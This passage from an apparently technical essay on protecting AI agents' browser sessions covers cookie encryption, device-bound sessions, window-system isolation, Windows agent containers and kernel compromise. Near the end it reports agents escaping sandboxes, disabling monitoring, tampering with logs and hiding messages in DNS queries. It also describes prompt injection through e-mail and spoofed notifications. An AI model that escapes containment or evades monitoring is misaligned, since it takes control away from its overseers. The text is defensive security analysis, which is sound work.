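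3. The service encrypts the key together with the file path of the program that made the request, which is Chrome's own location on the disk.
4. When Chrome next needs its cookies, it asks the service to decrypt the key.
5. The service compares the path of the requesting program with the stored path, and returns the key only if they match.
6. Chrome decrypts the cookies and keeps them in its own memory while it uses them.

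If the game makes the same request from its own folder, the paths differ and the service refuses.

The important change is that the check now runs in a system service rather than with the user's rights. The game can tamper with most things that belong to the traveller, but not with that service unless it gains more privileges. According to Google, malware now has to obtain system privileges or inject code into Chrome. Legitimate software has little reason to inject code into Chrome, so antivirus programs are more likely to notice when malware does. Chrome also records an event in the Windows log when verification fails, although Google intended this mainly for finding compatibility problems.

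The service verifies the user and the file path, according to Chromium's notes on the code. This is a weaker check than Google suggests by describing it as one of the application's "identity". The notes warn that it is safe only for programs installed in a trusted location such as the Program Files folder, where ordinary programs cannot write. Anywhere else, an attacker could put a different program at the expected path. A browser that a harness unpacks into the user's own folder does not meet this condition, even if it comes from the same source code as Chrome.

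App-Bound Encryption does not protect cookies after step 6. A program can get the decrypted cookies by reading the browser's memory, by injecting code into it, or by connecting to the control port, in which case Chrome decrypts them itself. Harris reports that the new protection led to a substantial reduction in this kind of account hijacking, followed by the rise in attacks through remote debugging. Google has published no figures with either statement. Both trends are plausible, since malware authors would have had little reason to change their methods if the old ones had still worked well.

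Other stored secrets may have weaker protection. In 2024, Google planned to extend App-Bound Encryption to passwords and payment data. The security FAQ still describes Windows passwords as protected by the Data Protection API, with a key that any program run by the same user can access, but this entry may be out of date. On macOS, Chrome encrypts saved passwords with a key in the system's Keychain, which can limit access to specific applications. On Linux, it keeps the key in the desktop's password wallet. If there is no wallet, Chrome stores the passwords unencrypted. Agents commonly run on Linux servers without a desktop, which often have no wallet.

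### Device Bound Session Credentials

App-Bound Encryption makes a session token harder to steal, and Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) make a stolen token less useful. Websites normally accept a token from whoever presents it, so the game could send the traveller's airline cookie to a criminal in another country, who could load it into his own browser and be logged in as her.

With DBSC, the browser also has to prove from time to time that it holds a private key, and the key is meant never to leave the computer. On Windows, Chrome keeps the key in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most recent PCs. On a Mac it uses Apple's Secure Enclave. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, describes the exchange between browser and website:

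1. The traveller logs in, and the airline's server includes a special header in its response.
2. Chrome has the security chip create a key pair and sends the public key to the server.
3. The server stores the public key and gives Chrome a session cookie with a short life.
4. When the cookie is about to expire, Chrome contacts the server again. The server can send a challenge, which the private key must sign.
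5. The server checks the signature with the stored public key. If it is correct, Chrome receives a fresh cookie.

A thief who copies a cookie can use it until it expires, but he cannot sign the next challenge. If the airline's cookies last ten minutes, he has at most that long. That may be enough time to cancel a flight, but it is too short for selling the session, which Ackerman and colleagues describe as a common use of stolen cookies.

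This protection doesn't depend on keeping malware away from the browser's files and memory, because even an attacker with administrator rights should not be able to copy the private key out of the chip. The trusted computing base includes the chip, the code that creates the key and the website's server, but keeping the cookie file secret matters much less than before.

W3C's draft standard *Device Bound Session Credentials* (DBSC, 2025) states that DBSC does not prevent an attacker who is present on the device from using the session there. The private key cannot leave the device, but any program running as the user can probably still request signatures. DBSC also fails if the attacker has tampered with the browser before the session begins, because he can then register his own key. The server receives evidence that the same key is still in use, but no guarantee about the condition of the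 device.

The requirement for a clean start is a problem for agents. Someone who has used the same browser for a year may have logged in long before any malware arrived. An agent that begins each task with an empty browser has to log in again every time, and each login is another opportunity for any malware already running.

Single sign-on, which lets a user log in to many websites with one account, has a similar weakness. Identity providers often don't ask for a password if the user is already logged in, so malware could log in to a second website by itself and register its own key there. The W3C draft proposes that the second website use the same key as the original login, so that a session created before the infection also protects later ones. Ackerman and colleagues list this among the features still under development.

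DBSC may also hinder some legitimate agents. If a user gives a remote agent access by copying cookies from her laptop, those cookies should soon stop working, as they would for a thief. She would have to log in on the remote machine, which would then hold the key. Rented servers do not always offer a security chip, and without one the session may be an ordinary one that is not tied to the machine. Google is exploring keys held in software for such devices.

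The harness also has secrets that DBSC doesn't cover. A white paper by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, distinguishes browser cookies from the access tokens that other applications use, which need a different technique called Demonstrating Proof of Possession. DBSC therefore doesn't help an agent that reads the mailbox through a programming interface instead of the browser.

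### How widely DBSC works in late 2026

Chrome began to offer DBSC on Windows in early 2026. Rubery says it started with version 145, while Ackerman and colleagues, writing in April, say version 146. They also say that Google saw significantly less session theft in the sessions it protected, but again give no figure. In May, Google announced in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) that DBSC was on by default for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows, including personal ones, and that administrators could not turn it off. If the traveller's mailbox is a Gmail account and her laptop runs Windows, her mailbox session should be bound to the laptop. Her airline session is bound only if the airline has added support on its servers.

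Availability on macOS is less certain. Helme writes in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* that a gradual rollout began with Chrome 147. His own Mac was in a control group for which Google had turned off key creation. Chrome received the website's offer but dropped it without an error message, so the session looked ordinary to the server. TechSpot's *Chrome's new security feature could make stolen session cookies virtually useless* (2026) gives different version numbers, 147 for Windows and 150 for macOS, and says that only some users had the feature as of August. The gradual rollout may explain the difference.

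Chromium promised eventual support for all its platforms in its *Intent to Ship* announcement, but the source code that Helme quotes leaves DBSC off by default everywhere except Windows, so an agent on a Linux server should not rely on it. TechSpot also found it unclear whether other Chromium-based browsers, which include many agentic browsers, would adopt DBSC.

If the browser or website doesn't support DBSC, the session continues with an ordinary cookie. This makes DBSC easy to introduce, but users and websites can easily believe a session is protected when it isn't. *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes two faults that Helme's company, Report URI, found during its deployment, both of which silently turned bound sessions back into ordinary ones. An operator who relies on DBSC should check each important account in Chrome's developer tools, which list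 the bound sessions.

### A session driven in place

Suppose the traveller has an up-to-date Chrome on Windows, her cookies are encrypted, and both websites have bound her sessions to the laptop. If the agent's harness controls the browser through a network port, the game can still connect to that port, open the airline's page and click "Cancel booking".

Neither App-Bound Encryption nor DBSC makes a difference. Chrome decrypts its own cookies as usual, and if the cookie is about to expire, Chrome gets a signature from the security chip. The airline receives the right cookie from the right computer, backed by the right key, so the game can use the session without ever obtaining its token.

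Ackerman and colleagues and the W3C draft present DBSC as a way to stop stolen sessions from being used on other devices. The draft argues that malware is easier to detect when it has to act on the victim's own device. That is reasonable for a person who would notice her browser opening pages by itself, but a user expects an agent's browser to do this. The agent's clicks and the game's clicks may also look alike to the website and to monitoring software on the laptop. Forcing malware to stay local is therefore probably less useful for agents than for people.

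The most useful measure against this attack is to control which programs can send commands. A pipe removes the address the game connected to. A process boundary between the game and the harness stops the game from bypassing the pipe.

### What administrator rights add

If the traveller approves the game's request for administrator rights, most of the software protections fail. On Windows, the game can use the debugging privilege to read the browser's memory, and it can get past App-Bound Encryption. Google acknowledges this and says the encryption works best in companies whose employees cannot run downloaded programs as administrators. On Linux, the game passes the ptrace check at every Yama setting except the strictest. On macOS, the hardened runtime protects the browser better, provided System Integrity Protection is on.

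An administrator can also capture the agent's session data without reading the browser's memory. Chromium's security FAQ explains that someone who installs a new trust anchor, a certificate that the computer uses to verify websites, can read and alter encrypted web traffic. That traffic includes the session cookies and everything the agent reads or submits. Companies do this to inspect their employees' connections, and Chrome allows it by design.

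Extensions can also give other programs a way into the browser. On a managed computer, administrators can install them without asking the user. Chromium's *Security FAQ* for extensions does not count it as a security bug when malicious software outside the browser adds an extension. Malware with enough access could install the kind of extension that LayerX used against Claude for Chrome.

An administrator can use the private key in the security chip on that computer but should not be able to copy it off. Removing the malware therefore also ends the access, provided that the session began on a clean machine. An attacker who reaches the kernel can also interfere with the checks.

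### Why Chromium excludes local attackers

Chromium does not treat most of these attacks as security bugs. According to its FAQ, an attacker who can run software as the user can replace program files, change settings and read any data the user's account owns. The FAQ says "nothing Chrome can do would provide a serious guarantee of defense" against such an attacker. The same applies to remotely infected computers and publicly accessible debugging ports.

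Other browser developers agree. Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* begins its series on commonly misreported bugs with local attacks and says the reasoning applies to all modern browsers. Academic work often takes the vendors' approach too. Zheng and colleagues, for example, consider only remote attackers in their study of browser bugs, so their counts don't measure how well a browser resists another program on the same machine.

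App-Bound Encryption and DBSC are compatible with Chromium's FAQ, which is about guarantees. Google claims only that App-Bound Encryption makes theft harder to carry out and easier to detect. Both mechanisms also rely on something outside the browser. App-Bound Encryption uses a service with system privileges, and DBSC uses a security chip. On balance, this supports Chromium's argument that a program cannot defend itself against another program with the same privileges, although a more privileged part of the system can defend it.

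The argument holds only if the attacker is using the same account as the browser. The FAQ advises people who share a computer to use separate accounts. The traveller could do the same for her agent, giving it a separate account with its own browser, harness and files.

The game and the browser would then run as different users. On Windows and Linux, the normal restrictions between users would keep the game out of the agent's memory, its private files and its end of the pipe. Chromium's reason for not defending against local attackers does not apply here, because the operating system is supposed to stop this one. The separate account also prevents an agent deceived by a hostile e-mail from reading the traveller's private documents, unless she has shared them.

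The arrangement has several weak points:

- If the harness uses a network port, the game can still connect from the traveller's account. A separate account without a pipe, or some other control on access to the port, leaves the session open.
- The first account on a home computer is often an administrator account. If the traveller approves the wrong request, the game can cross into the agent's account.
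- Programs inside the agent's account are still not well separated from each other. If the agent can install software or run downloaded code, it may bring an attacker in by itself, and Chromium's argument then applies in full.
- Nobody is watching. Google expects that more conspicuous attacks will be caught, but this requires monitoring software or a person to look at the alerts. For an agent that stays logged in for weeks, the "temporary access" that the W3C draft accepts as unavoidable could last for weeks too.

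The FAQ's other suggestions are harder to apply to an agent. Locking the screen protects the computer from someone who sits down at it, but the agent's session has to keep running behind the lock. Disk encryption helps if a thief takes the laptop while it is switched off, but an unattended agent needs it switched on. Storing fewer passwords and cookies works well if the traveller is willing to log in again for each task. Even with separate accounts, other programs may be able to see the agent's screen or send it keystrokes if the accounts share a desktop.

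## Separating the agent's keyboard, mouse and screen from the user's

On a shared desktop, the game could click in the agent's browser without reading the browser's memory, even if the agent has its own account. The agent also puts the traveller at risk, because if it can click anywhere on the screen, it can operate the traveller's password manager as easily as the airline's website.

### How a click reaches the page

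When the traveller clicks "Change flight" herself, the click takes roughly this path:

1. The mouse reports a button press, and a driver in the kernel turns the report into an input event.
2. The window system, the part of the operating system that manages windows and the pointer, finds the window under the pointer and delivers the event to the program that owns it.
3. The browser process receives the event, works out which page or frame is at that position, and passes the click to the right renderer process.
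4. The renderer process finds the button, and the page's code responds.

A harness that uses the control port sends a click's coordinates directly to the browser process, so the click enters at step 3. The pointer on the screen doesn't move, and the browser doesn't need a visible window. Browsers label clicks as untrusted if a page's own scripts create them, but Chromium labels clicks from both the mouse and the control port as trusted. The airline's page therefore has no simple way to distinguish the harness's clicks from the user's.

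Some agents click through the operating system instead. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced Copilot Actions, an agent that uses vision to click, type and scroll in ordinary programs as a person would. This software-generated input typically enters at step 2. It works with any program, but on a shared desktop the agent and the user compete for one pointer.

The game would need its own kernel driver, and therefore administrator rights, to interfere at step 1. Someone with physical access could also plug in a small device that imitates a keyboard. Step 2 is easier to attack. On many systems, an ordinary program can get a copy of every keystroke from the window system, generate clicks, or raise a window under the pointer just before the traveller clicks. The last of these is a form of UI spoofing, in which a program imitates or covers another program's interface.

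Clicks and keystrokes sent through the control port skip step 2, so a keylogger there doesn't record what the harness types, and a window on top of the browser doesn't catch the harness's clicks. The game can still interfere indirectly, for example by resizing the browser window after the harness has taken a screenshot. The page may then rearrange, and a click at the old coordinates can land on a different button. A harness that refers to elements by identifier is less vulnerable to this. If the game can connect to the control port, it can observe, forge and redirect the agent's actions regardless of the window system's rules.

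### Rules on Windows, Linux and macOS

Windows applies its integrity levels to input as well as to memory. User Interface Privilege Isolation prevents a program from sending most window messages or simulated input to a program at a higher level, or intercepting its keystrokes. This stops a low-integrity renderer process from operating the rest of the desktop, but a game could still interfere with the browser's input because it runs at the same medium level as the browser process. The user could raise the browser's level by running it as an administrator, but a hostile page that broke out of the browser would then have administrator rights too. The rule also does not generally prevent one program from capturing an image of another program's window.

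Sessions provide a stronger separation. Windows gives each user who logs in a session with its own desktop, clipboard and input. Programs in one session cannot send window messages to windows in another. In Windows Vista, Microsoft moved system services into their own session, partly because programs on the user's desktop had been able to attack privileged services by sending messages to the services' windows.

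X11, the older of the two window systems commonly used on Linux, treats almost every connected program as trusted, so any of them can read all keystrokes, capture the whole screen and simulate mouse clicks. Running the agent under a separate account is little help if the user lets that account connect to her own X11 display. A common remedy is to give the agent its own X11 server, often with a virtual screen that exists only in memory. Programs need a secret to connect to this server, and the agent's account can keep that secret in a private file.

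Wayland, the newer system, delivers input only to the program it is meant for and does not let programs see each other's windows. A program that wants to capture the screen or control the pointer normally has to go through a dialog in which the user gives permission. This protection has some gaps:

- Some Wayland desktops offer screen capture or virtual keyboards to programs without asking the user.
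- Older programs run through a compatibility layer that gives them a shared X11 server, where they can spy on each other again. An agent's browser therefore gets less protection if it starts in X11 mode.
- A program with the user's own rights can often avoid the window system. For example, the game could edit the shortcut that starts the agent's browser so that the browser opens a control port.

macOS decides app by app. An app needs the Accessibility permission to control other apps, Input Monitoring to read keystrokes meant for them, and Screen Recording to capture their windows. The game has none of these unless the traveller grants them, even though it runs under her account.

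However, an agent that clicks through the operating system needs the Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions, which both cover far more than the browser. If the traveller starts the harness from a terminal window, macOS may attach these permissions to the terminal app, and other scripts she starts from the same terminal can then use them too. A harness that works only through the control port needs neither permission, which is a good reason to prefer one on a Mac.

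### The clipboard and screenshots as input

Programs on the same Windows or X11 desktop can generally read and replace the clipboard, and macOS has long allowed much the same. Wayland normally offers the clipboard only to the program whose window has keyboard focus.

Some harnesses paste long texts instead of typing them. If the agent shares the traveller's clipboard, the game can change the text between copying and pasting. Criminals already do this to replace cryptocurrency addresses with their own. The agent could also paste a password that the traveller copied from her password manager a moment earlier. A web page can usually write to the clipboard when someone clicks on it, so an agent that clicks "Copy booking code" may copy text that the page's owner chose for another purpose.

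A screenshot taken through the browser's control port contains only the page, because the browser draws the image, but one taken through the operating system can contain everything on the desktop, including a private message that pops up. The harness then sends the whole image to the model's provider.

A screenshot of the whole desktop lets other programs influence the model. A game with no access to the browser could show a false notification saying that an airline requires another payment. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) warns of prompt injection through interface elements as well as documents. Capturing only part of the screen reduces the exposure, although a hostile web page can still put text in the part the agent needs to see.

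### Agent accounts and agent workspace

In October 2025, Microsoft announced a design in which an agent gets its own Windows account and works in its own session. The account is a standard, non-administrator account, and Windows creates it only when the user enables the feature. Copilot Actions and the programs it opens run under this account, so Windows can apply different rules to the agent and distinguish its actions from the user's.

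The agent works in an "agent workspace", which has its own desktop and limits the agent's view of the user's desktop. In the first preview, the workspace is a separate Windows session. According to Microsoft, this is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations, and the user can keep working while the agent runs. Windows treats the agent much like another logged-in user. In the preview, a user who tried to shut down the computer during a Copilot task could see a warning that someone else was still using it.

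Microsoft says the workspace rests on "recognized security boundaries" that it will defend under its usual criteria for security fixes. Microsoft should therefore treat a way out of the workspace as a vulnerability, which makes this commitment more useful than a general promise of safety. The company also promised that users could monitor the agent's actions and take over at any time.

The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so enables it for everyone on the computer. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* reports that Microsoft advises users to enable it only if they understand the security implications.

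At first, agents could obtain read and write access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user could withdraw that access only by turning off the whole feature. By December 2025, newer preview builds asked for consent by default and let the user choose "allow always", "ask every time" or "never allow" for each agent. The choice covers all six folders together, so the user cannot share Downloads but keep Documents private.

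Microsoft extended the same arrangement to agent connectors, small programs that give an agent more tools. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced that connectors in Windows' own registry would run in a contained environment by default. Microsoft's technical documentation states that such a connector cannot directly reach the user's files, settings, credentials or windows, but can use the internet, run programs in the agent's session and, with consent, read user files.

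Microsoft explains that this consent applies to the app that uses the connectors, not to each connector. If the traveller lets a file-sorting connector read her documents, a browser connector in the same app can read them too. Some connectors cannot run in the agent's session because of how their developers packaged them. A Windows setting, which Microsoft intends for testing, lets them run with reduced protection.

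### Session isolation for other developers' agents

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit that other developers can build into their agents. A developer lists the files, network access and other resources the agent may use, and the operating system enforces the list. MXC's options include process isolation and session isolation, which treat the screen and keyboard very differently.

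Process isolation keeps the restricted program in the user's session. Holmwood, who read the published source code, describes in *MXC Internals* (2026) how Windows can stop such a program from reading or writing the clipboard, using other programs' windows, switching desktops or, on newer versions, injecting input. If the policy forbids a graphical interface entirely, the kernel rejects the system calls that programs use to draw windows. On macOS, MXC can block access to the window system, the clipboard and an interface for creating input.

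These restrictions protect the user's desktop from the agent's program. They don't restrict the game, which runs outside the container and can still try to capture the agent's window or click in it. The strictest setting also prevents an agent's browser from working with a visible window.

Session isolation runs the agent under its own account, away from the user's desktop, clipboard, input devices and active sessions. Microsoft says this mitigates UI spoofing, input injection and data leakage between sessions. It gave no test results, but the claim is reasonable given how Windows sessions work. From the traveller's session, the game should be unable to cover the agent's windows, send them clicks through the window system or read its clipboard, and the agent should be unable to do the same to her.

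Holmwood found that MXC sets up such a session by asking Windows to create a new agent user and sharing the requested folders with that user. It then starts the session, runs the program, stops the session and removes the account. The separate account protects the traveller's private data, because Windows denies other users access to her profile, her personal settings and the secrets encrypted for her account.

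In the June code, when MXC shared a folder, Windows also granted access to everything beneath it, so sharing the top of a drive would have exposed almost the whole computer. MXC's developers added a filter that dropped requests for drive roots and important system folders. The filter compared the text of folder names, and the developers acknowledged in their comments that alternative names and links could get past it. They called it an emergency measure until Windows offered a narrower form of sharing. At that stage, Microsoft warned developers not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary.

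### What has shipped, and whether a browser can use it

Microsoft said in June that the first release would support only non-interactive sessions, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) still reported this limit in July. Microsoft did not define "non-interactive", which in Windows usually means that programs run without a display or keyboard that a person can use. A browser can work this way in headless mode, drawing pages without a window while the harness controls it through a pipe. But the traveller could not watch the agent, correct a wrong click or type her password into the page.

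IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* reports that MXC became generally available for Windows 11 on 7 October 2026 and describes session containers as the option for agents that need a graphical interface. According to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, these containers have their own graphical environment, with a separate desktop and clipboard, where agents can use apps.

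A browser with an ordinary window should therefore be able to run in a session container. It is less clear whether the user can see that window and take control, as Microsoft promised for agent workspace, because an agent can have a desktop that no person can reach.

If the user can take over from the agent, her input has to pass through her own session to reach the agent's. When the traveller types her airline password into a window showing the agent's desktop, the game in her session may be able to record the keystrokes. Remote-desktop programs often synchronize the clipboard too, which would undo part of the separation. A viewer that only shows the agent's screen is safer, but the traveller would then need another way to log in.

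According to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal notes on the project, Microsoft removed its warning about security boundaries the day before the release without changing any of the isolation methods at the same time. The notes recommend treating MXC as protection against accidents rather than determined attackers. This caution is sensible for a new toolkit, but perhaps too harsh on session isolation, which relies on older Windows boundaries between users and sessions.

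Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that Microsoft postponed central management of the rules and the company-wide identity controls meant to separate an agent's activity from an employee's. A company that adopts session containers now may have to set up its own monitoring.

Windows also does not apply MXC to every agent automatically. Clubic notes that protection depends on whether an app has adopted MXC and which tasks it isolates. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot already support it, and support in Anthropic's Claude Code and Perplexity's products is planned. Even when an app uses MXC, the browser may stay in the user's session. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a scenario for coding agents in which the agent stays in that session and only its tool calls and code run in containers.

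### What the two sessions still share

Both sessions run on the same kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can reach both. An administrator can also cross between them, for example by starting a program in the other session. One of Microsoft's stated principles is that administrators and system services should have no special access to an agent, but this is still a goal, because ordinary Windows sessions don't prevent such access.

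The user's and agent's sessions normally share a network connection and a loopback address, so a game in the user's session can still click in the agent's browser through an open control port. An agent that follows instructions in a hostile e-mail can also upload anything it can read, unless a separate network rule blocks the upload.

Shared folders put both the agent and the traveller at risk. The game can put a document with hidden instructions in Downloads, where the agent may open it. An agent misled by a web page can replace an installer in Downloads or leave a harmful shortcut on the Desktop, and the traveller may later open either one with her own rights. Sharing only one empty folder for each task would reduce both risks, provided the agent doesn't need the other folders. Agents can also use folders open to every account and programs installed for all users, so the traveller should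 check what she has made available in these ways.

### The cost of losing the user's logins

A new Windows account starts without the traveller's browser profile. The agent cannot read the part of her account that stores her cookies, and none of the six shared folders normally contains them. Copying the profile would not reliably preserve her logins, because of App-Bound Encryption and DBSC. The agent has to log in to the mailbox and the airline again, possibly with a code from her phone.

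This is very inconvenient when an agent's main attraction is that it can use everything its user has already set up. The inconvenience may lead developers to keep agents in the user's session. Or they may leave the agent's browser logged in for months, which restores the convenience but gives an attacker a second session to steal.

The lack of logins also provides much of the protection. A misled agent using the traveller's everyday browser might reach her bank, her employer's systems and her social media accounts. In its own browser, it can reach only the accounts she has given it access to. She may not need to share her whole mailbox, because she could save the airline's email as a file in the task's folder. Many airlines also let a passenger change a booking with a reference code and a surname. The agent would then need no permanent login for this task, though she would have to do some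 preparation herself.

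## What a compromised kernel can do

An attacker whose code runs inside the kernel can ignore the separations between processes, accounts and sessions, because the kernel is what enforces them.

### The kernel's powers over a session

Suppose the game has got its own code into the kernel of the traveller's laptop.

Each process uses its own memory addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones using page tables that the kernel writes. Two processes are separate only because their tables lead to different parts of the laptop's memory. A hostile kernel can add an entry that leads to the browser's memory and read the session token there. It can read the harness's memory the same way and find the text of the mailbox or a password that the harness is about to type. It can also change what it finds, such as the date in a command for the airline.

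Keyboard input and screen output also pass through the kernel. A kernel driver receives keystrokes before any program does, so a compromised kernel can record them, drop them or invent new ones. It can also copy or alter the image on the screen, so the traveller might see a booking for Friday while the browser changes it to Sunday.

Almost everything a process does outside its own memory requires a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The browser relies on the kernel for file contents, the time and incoming network data. Encryption hides the network traffic, but the keys are in the browser's memory, which the kernel can read.

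A compromised kernel therefore defeats most of the protections described so far. The agent's separate account is an entry in the kernel's records, and the kernel copies the data that passes through the harness's pipe. App-Bound Encryption relies on the kernel to identify the program making a request. The main exception is DBSC's private key, which even the kernel should not be able to copy out of the security chip.

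A compromised kernel also can't protect the host from the agent. A hostile page that escapes its renderer process and takes control of the host's kernel can read the traveller's documents, whatever rules apply to the agent's account. Taking control this way usually requires a kernel bug.

### Administrator rights and kernel control

The kernel can deny an administrator's requests, so in theory there is a boundary between administrator and kernel. Windows has this boundary, but Microsoft does not promise to defend it.

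Microsoft publishes the criteria by which it decides whether to fix a reported flaw in Windows with a security update. In general, the flaw must be severe enough and must break either a security boundary or one of certain security features. The version of May 2026 names ten boundaries, several of which matter to an agent's browser:

- A process cannot access or tamper with another process's code and data without authorization. The same applies between users and between logon sessions.
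- A process without administrator rights cannot access or tamper with the kernel.
- A virtual machine under Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, cannot access or tamper with another virtual machine.

The list excludes the separation between administrators and the ordinary Windows kernel. Microsoft counts administrators as part of Windows' trusted computing base because they can turn off security features and uninstall updates.

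This exclusion weakens several features that seem to restrict administrators. Microsoft classes protected processes as "defense in depth", which means it does not fix bypasses by default. Shielded virtual machines are meant to protect their secrets from a malicious host administrator. Microsoft classes them the same way because they depend partly on that administrator being unable to compromise the kernel.

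The prompt where the traveller clicked "Yes" belongs to User Account Control, another feature in this class. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that the feature's design soon proved not to provide a hard boundary. Microsoft built a stricter feature, Administrator Protection, but had disabled it as of 1 December 2025 because of a compatibility problem.

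Administrators usually get code into the kernel by installing a driver, a program that runs inside the kernel, often to operate a device. Windows normally loads a driver only if it has an accepted signature. The signature shows where the driver came from and that nobody has changed it since, but a signed driver can still have bugs. Some genuine drivers let other programs read and write kernel memory, for example because the manufacturer wanted a simple way to adjust the hardware. An attacker with administrator rights can install one of these drivers and use its flaw to take over the kernel, often even if the computer doesn't have the device the driver was written for.

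Microsoft maintains a blocklist of vulnerable drivers and has enabled it by default since Windows 11 22H2. Landau, writing for the software company Elastic, called this a move in the right direction but noted that automatic updates typically arrived only once or twice a year. A blocklist also cannot stop a driver whose flaw nobody has reported.

An attacker can also bring back old flaws. SC Media's *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw* describes how researchers at the security company SafeBreach replaced parts of the Windows kernel with older versions. They argued that Microsoft's definition is too narrow because it does not account for malware that has gained administrator rights.

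Microsoft's position is consistent, because somebody has to be able to install drivers and change security settings. But the SafeBreach researchers have a point about home computers, where malware may need only one approved prompt. The safest assumption on Windows is that an attacker with administrator rights can soon control the kernel. Linux is similar unless the computer's owner has restricted what code the kernel can load. Recent Macs are stricter, because they load another company's kernel extension only after the owner restarts the computer and lowers its security settings.

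### How often kernels fail

The number of published flaws is a poor measure of how often attackers take over kernels. Since February 2024, the Linux kernel's developers have assigned their own vulnerability numbers, giving one to almost any fix that might affect security. This produces thousands of entries a year, many for devices or features that a given computer does not use. An attacker in a renderer process can use only flaws in the few parts of the kernel that the sandbox lets the process reach.

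Incidents involving agents provide more direct evidence. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) cites cases in which agents used misconfigurations and software bugs to escape from containers and virtual machines. It also cites an OpenAI report of several escapes from different sandboxes during training. Later audits found that some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. In these cases the agent was the attacker, so keeping hostile pages away from it would not have been enough.

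An agent can escape without a kernel flaw. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) mentions an incident that OpenAI reported in September 2026. A research agent reached an outside chatbot by hiding its messages in DNS queries, the lookups that translate website names into network addresses. The network filter did not cover these queries, so even a flawless kernel would not have stopped the agent.

Security tools can also add risky code to the kernel. Linux's eBPF facility loads small programs into the running kernel, where they can monitor and block system calls. A verifier checks each one before it runs, because a faulty program could damage the kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier research that found logic bugs in this verifier.

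Agents have been described as "experts at exploiting security defects". Incident reports alone cannot show how good agents are at this, because they record successes and omit most failures. They do show that developers cannot assume a flaw will go unused just because it is hard to find. An agent can test many routes with little effort, and may do so while working on an unrelated task.

### What published agent designs assume

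A design for containing an agent may still depend on a sound kernel. AgentKernel (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), for example, runs on top of an ordinary operating system, despite its name. It works out which files and network addresses a tool may use and installs this list in the kernel through eBPF. If the tool or any process it starts breaks the rules, AgentKernel pauses that process. This is strong protection against a malicious tool, but it depends on the kernel applying the list correctly.

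In *The Cognitive Firewall*, Lan and Kaul (2026) combine models that look for prompt injections with a fixed check on the browser's network requests. They assume the attacker controls the content of a web page but cannot run programs on the user's device.

Two other designs put the agent in a virtual machine. Tracekit Box gives each task a microVM without a network card, and a program on the host controls what may leave it. KVM-Agent gives a programming agent full control of a replaceable Linux desktop. Nagashima designed it for researchers with limited resources (*Coding Agents in KVM*, 2026).

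The following table shows what each design states about its attacker and the components it trusts:

| Design | What the attacker may control | Host's kernel | What else must work correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentKernel, by Zou and colleagues | The agent's inputs and tools, and some of its stored memories | Trusted; a compromise is out of scope | AgentKernel itself, its connections to models, tools and storage, and a registry of agent identities |
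| Cognitive Firewall, by Lan and Kaul | The content of a web page | Trusted, as part of the operating system | The browser and the extension |
| Tracekit Box, by Ghosh | Everything inside the microVM | Trusted, with the rest of the host | The host's administrator and the program that signs decisions |
| KVM-Agent, by Nagashima | Everything inside the virtual machine | Trusted | The virtualization software, the firmware, the physical machine and its user |
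| Airlock, by Abdollahi and colleagues | The agent's virtual machine, and the host's operating system and hypervisor | Not trusted | The processor, its firmware and a second protected virtual machine |

AgentKernel and the Cognitive Firewall offer no protection once the kernel is compromised, and do not claim to. Leaving out that threat is reasonable for a defence against prompt injection, but a company worried about malware on its employees' laptops would need another defence.

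Tracekit Box and KVM-Agent are designed for the case where the kernel inside the virtual machine is hostile. KVM-Agent's guest has a firewall that blocks private network addresses, but Nagashima warns that an agent with administrator rights in the guest can turn it off. Any rule that such an agent must not be able to disable has to run outside the guest. Both designs protect the host from the agent, but not the reverse. The first version of Tracekit Box runs its virtual machine software without the "jailer", a wrapper meant to confine that software on the host, so an agent that broke out of the virtual machine would face one fewer obstacle.

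Airlock is the only one of the five that protects the agent's session from the host's kernel. It uses confidential VMs for this, but it still has to trust the kernel in the second VM, which checks the agent's requests. Its guarantees don't cover physical attacks.

### Hiding memory from the kernel

A hypervisor can protect a program from the kernel by controlling an extra step in the translation of memory addresses. Inside a virtual machine, the kernel's page tables lead to addresses that the kernel treats as physical memory, and the hypervisor translates these into real physical addresses. *Overshadow* (Chen, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2008) used this second translation so that a protected program could read its data as usual, while the kernel, reading the same memory, got only an encrypted version.

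If the browser were the protected program, a page of its memory (a block of fixed size) would go through these steps:

1. While the browser uses the page, the contents are in plain form and the hypervisor does not intervene.
2. The kernel tries to read the page, perhaps to move it to disk because memory is short. The page is missing from the kernel's view, so the processor hands control to the hypervisor.
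3. The hypervisor removes the page from the browser's view and encrypts it with a fresh random value, IV. It computes a hash, H, which is a short fingerprint of the encrypted page, and stores the pair (IV, H) where the kernel cannot change it unnoticed.
4. The kernel receives the encrypted page. It can copy it, save it or overwrite it.
5. When the browser needs the page again, the hypervisor computes the fingerprint a second time. If the result differs from H, it terminates the browser. Otherwise it decrypts the page and returns it to the browser's view.

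The kernel can keep managing memory it cannot read. If it tampers with a page or returns an old copy, the page no longer matches the stored pair.

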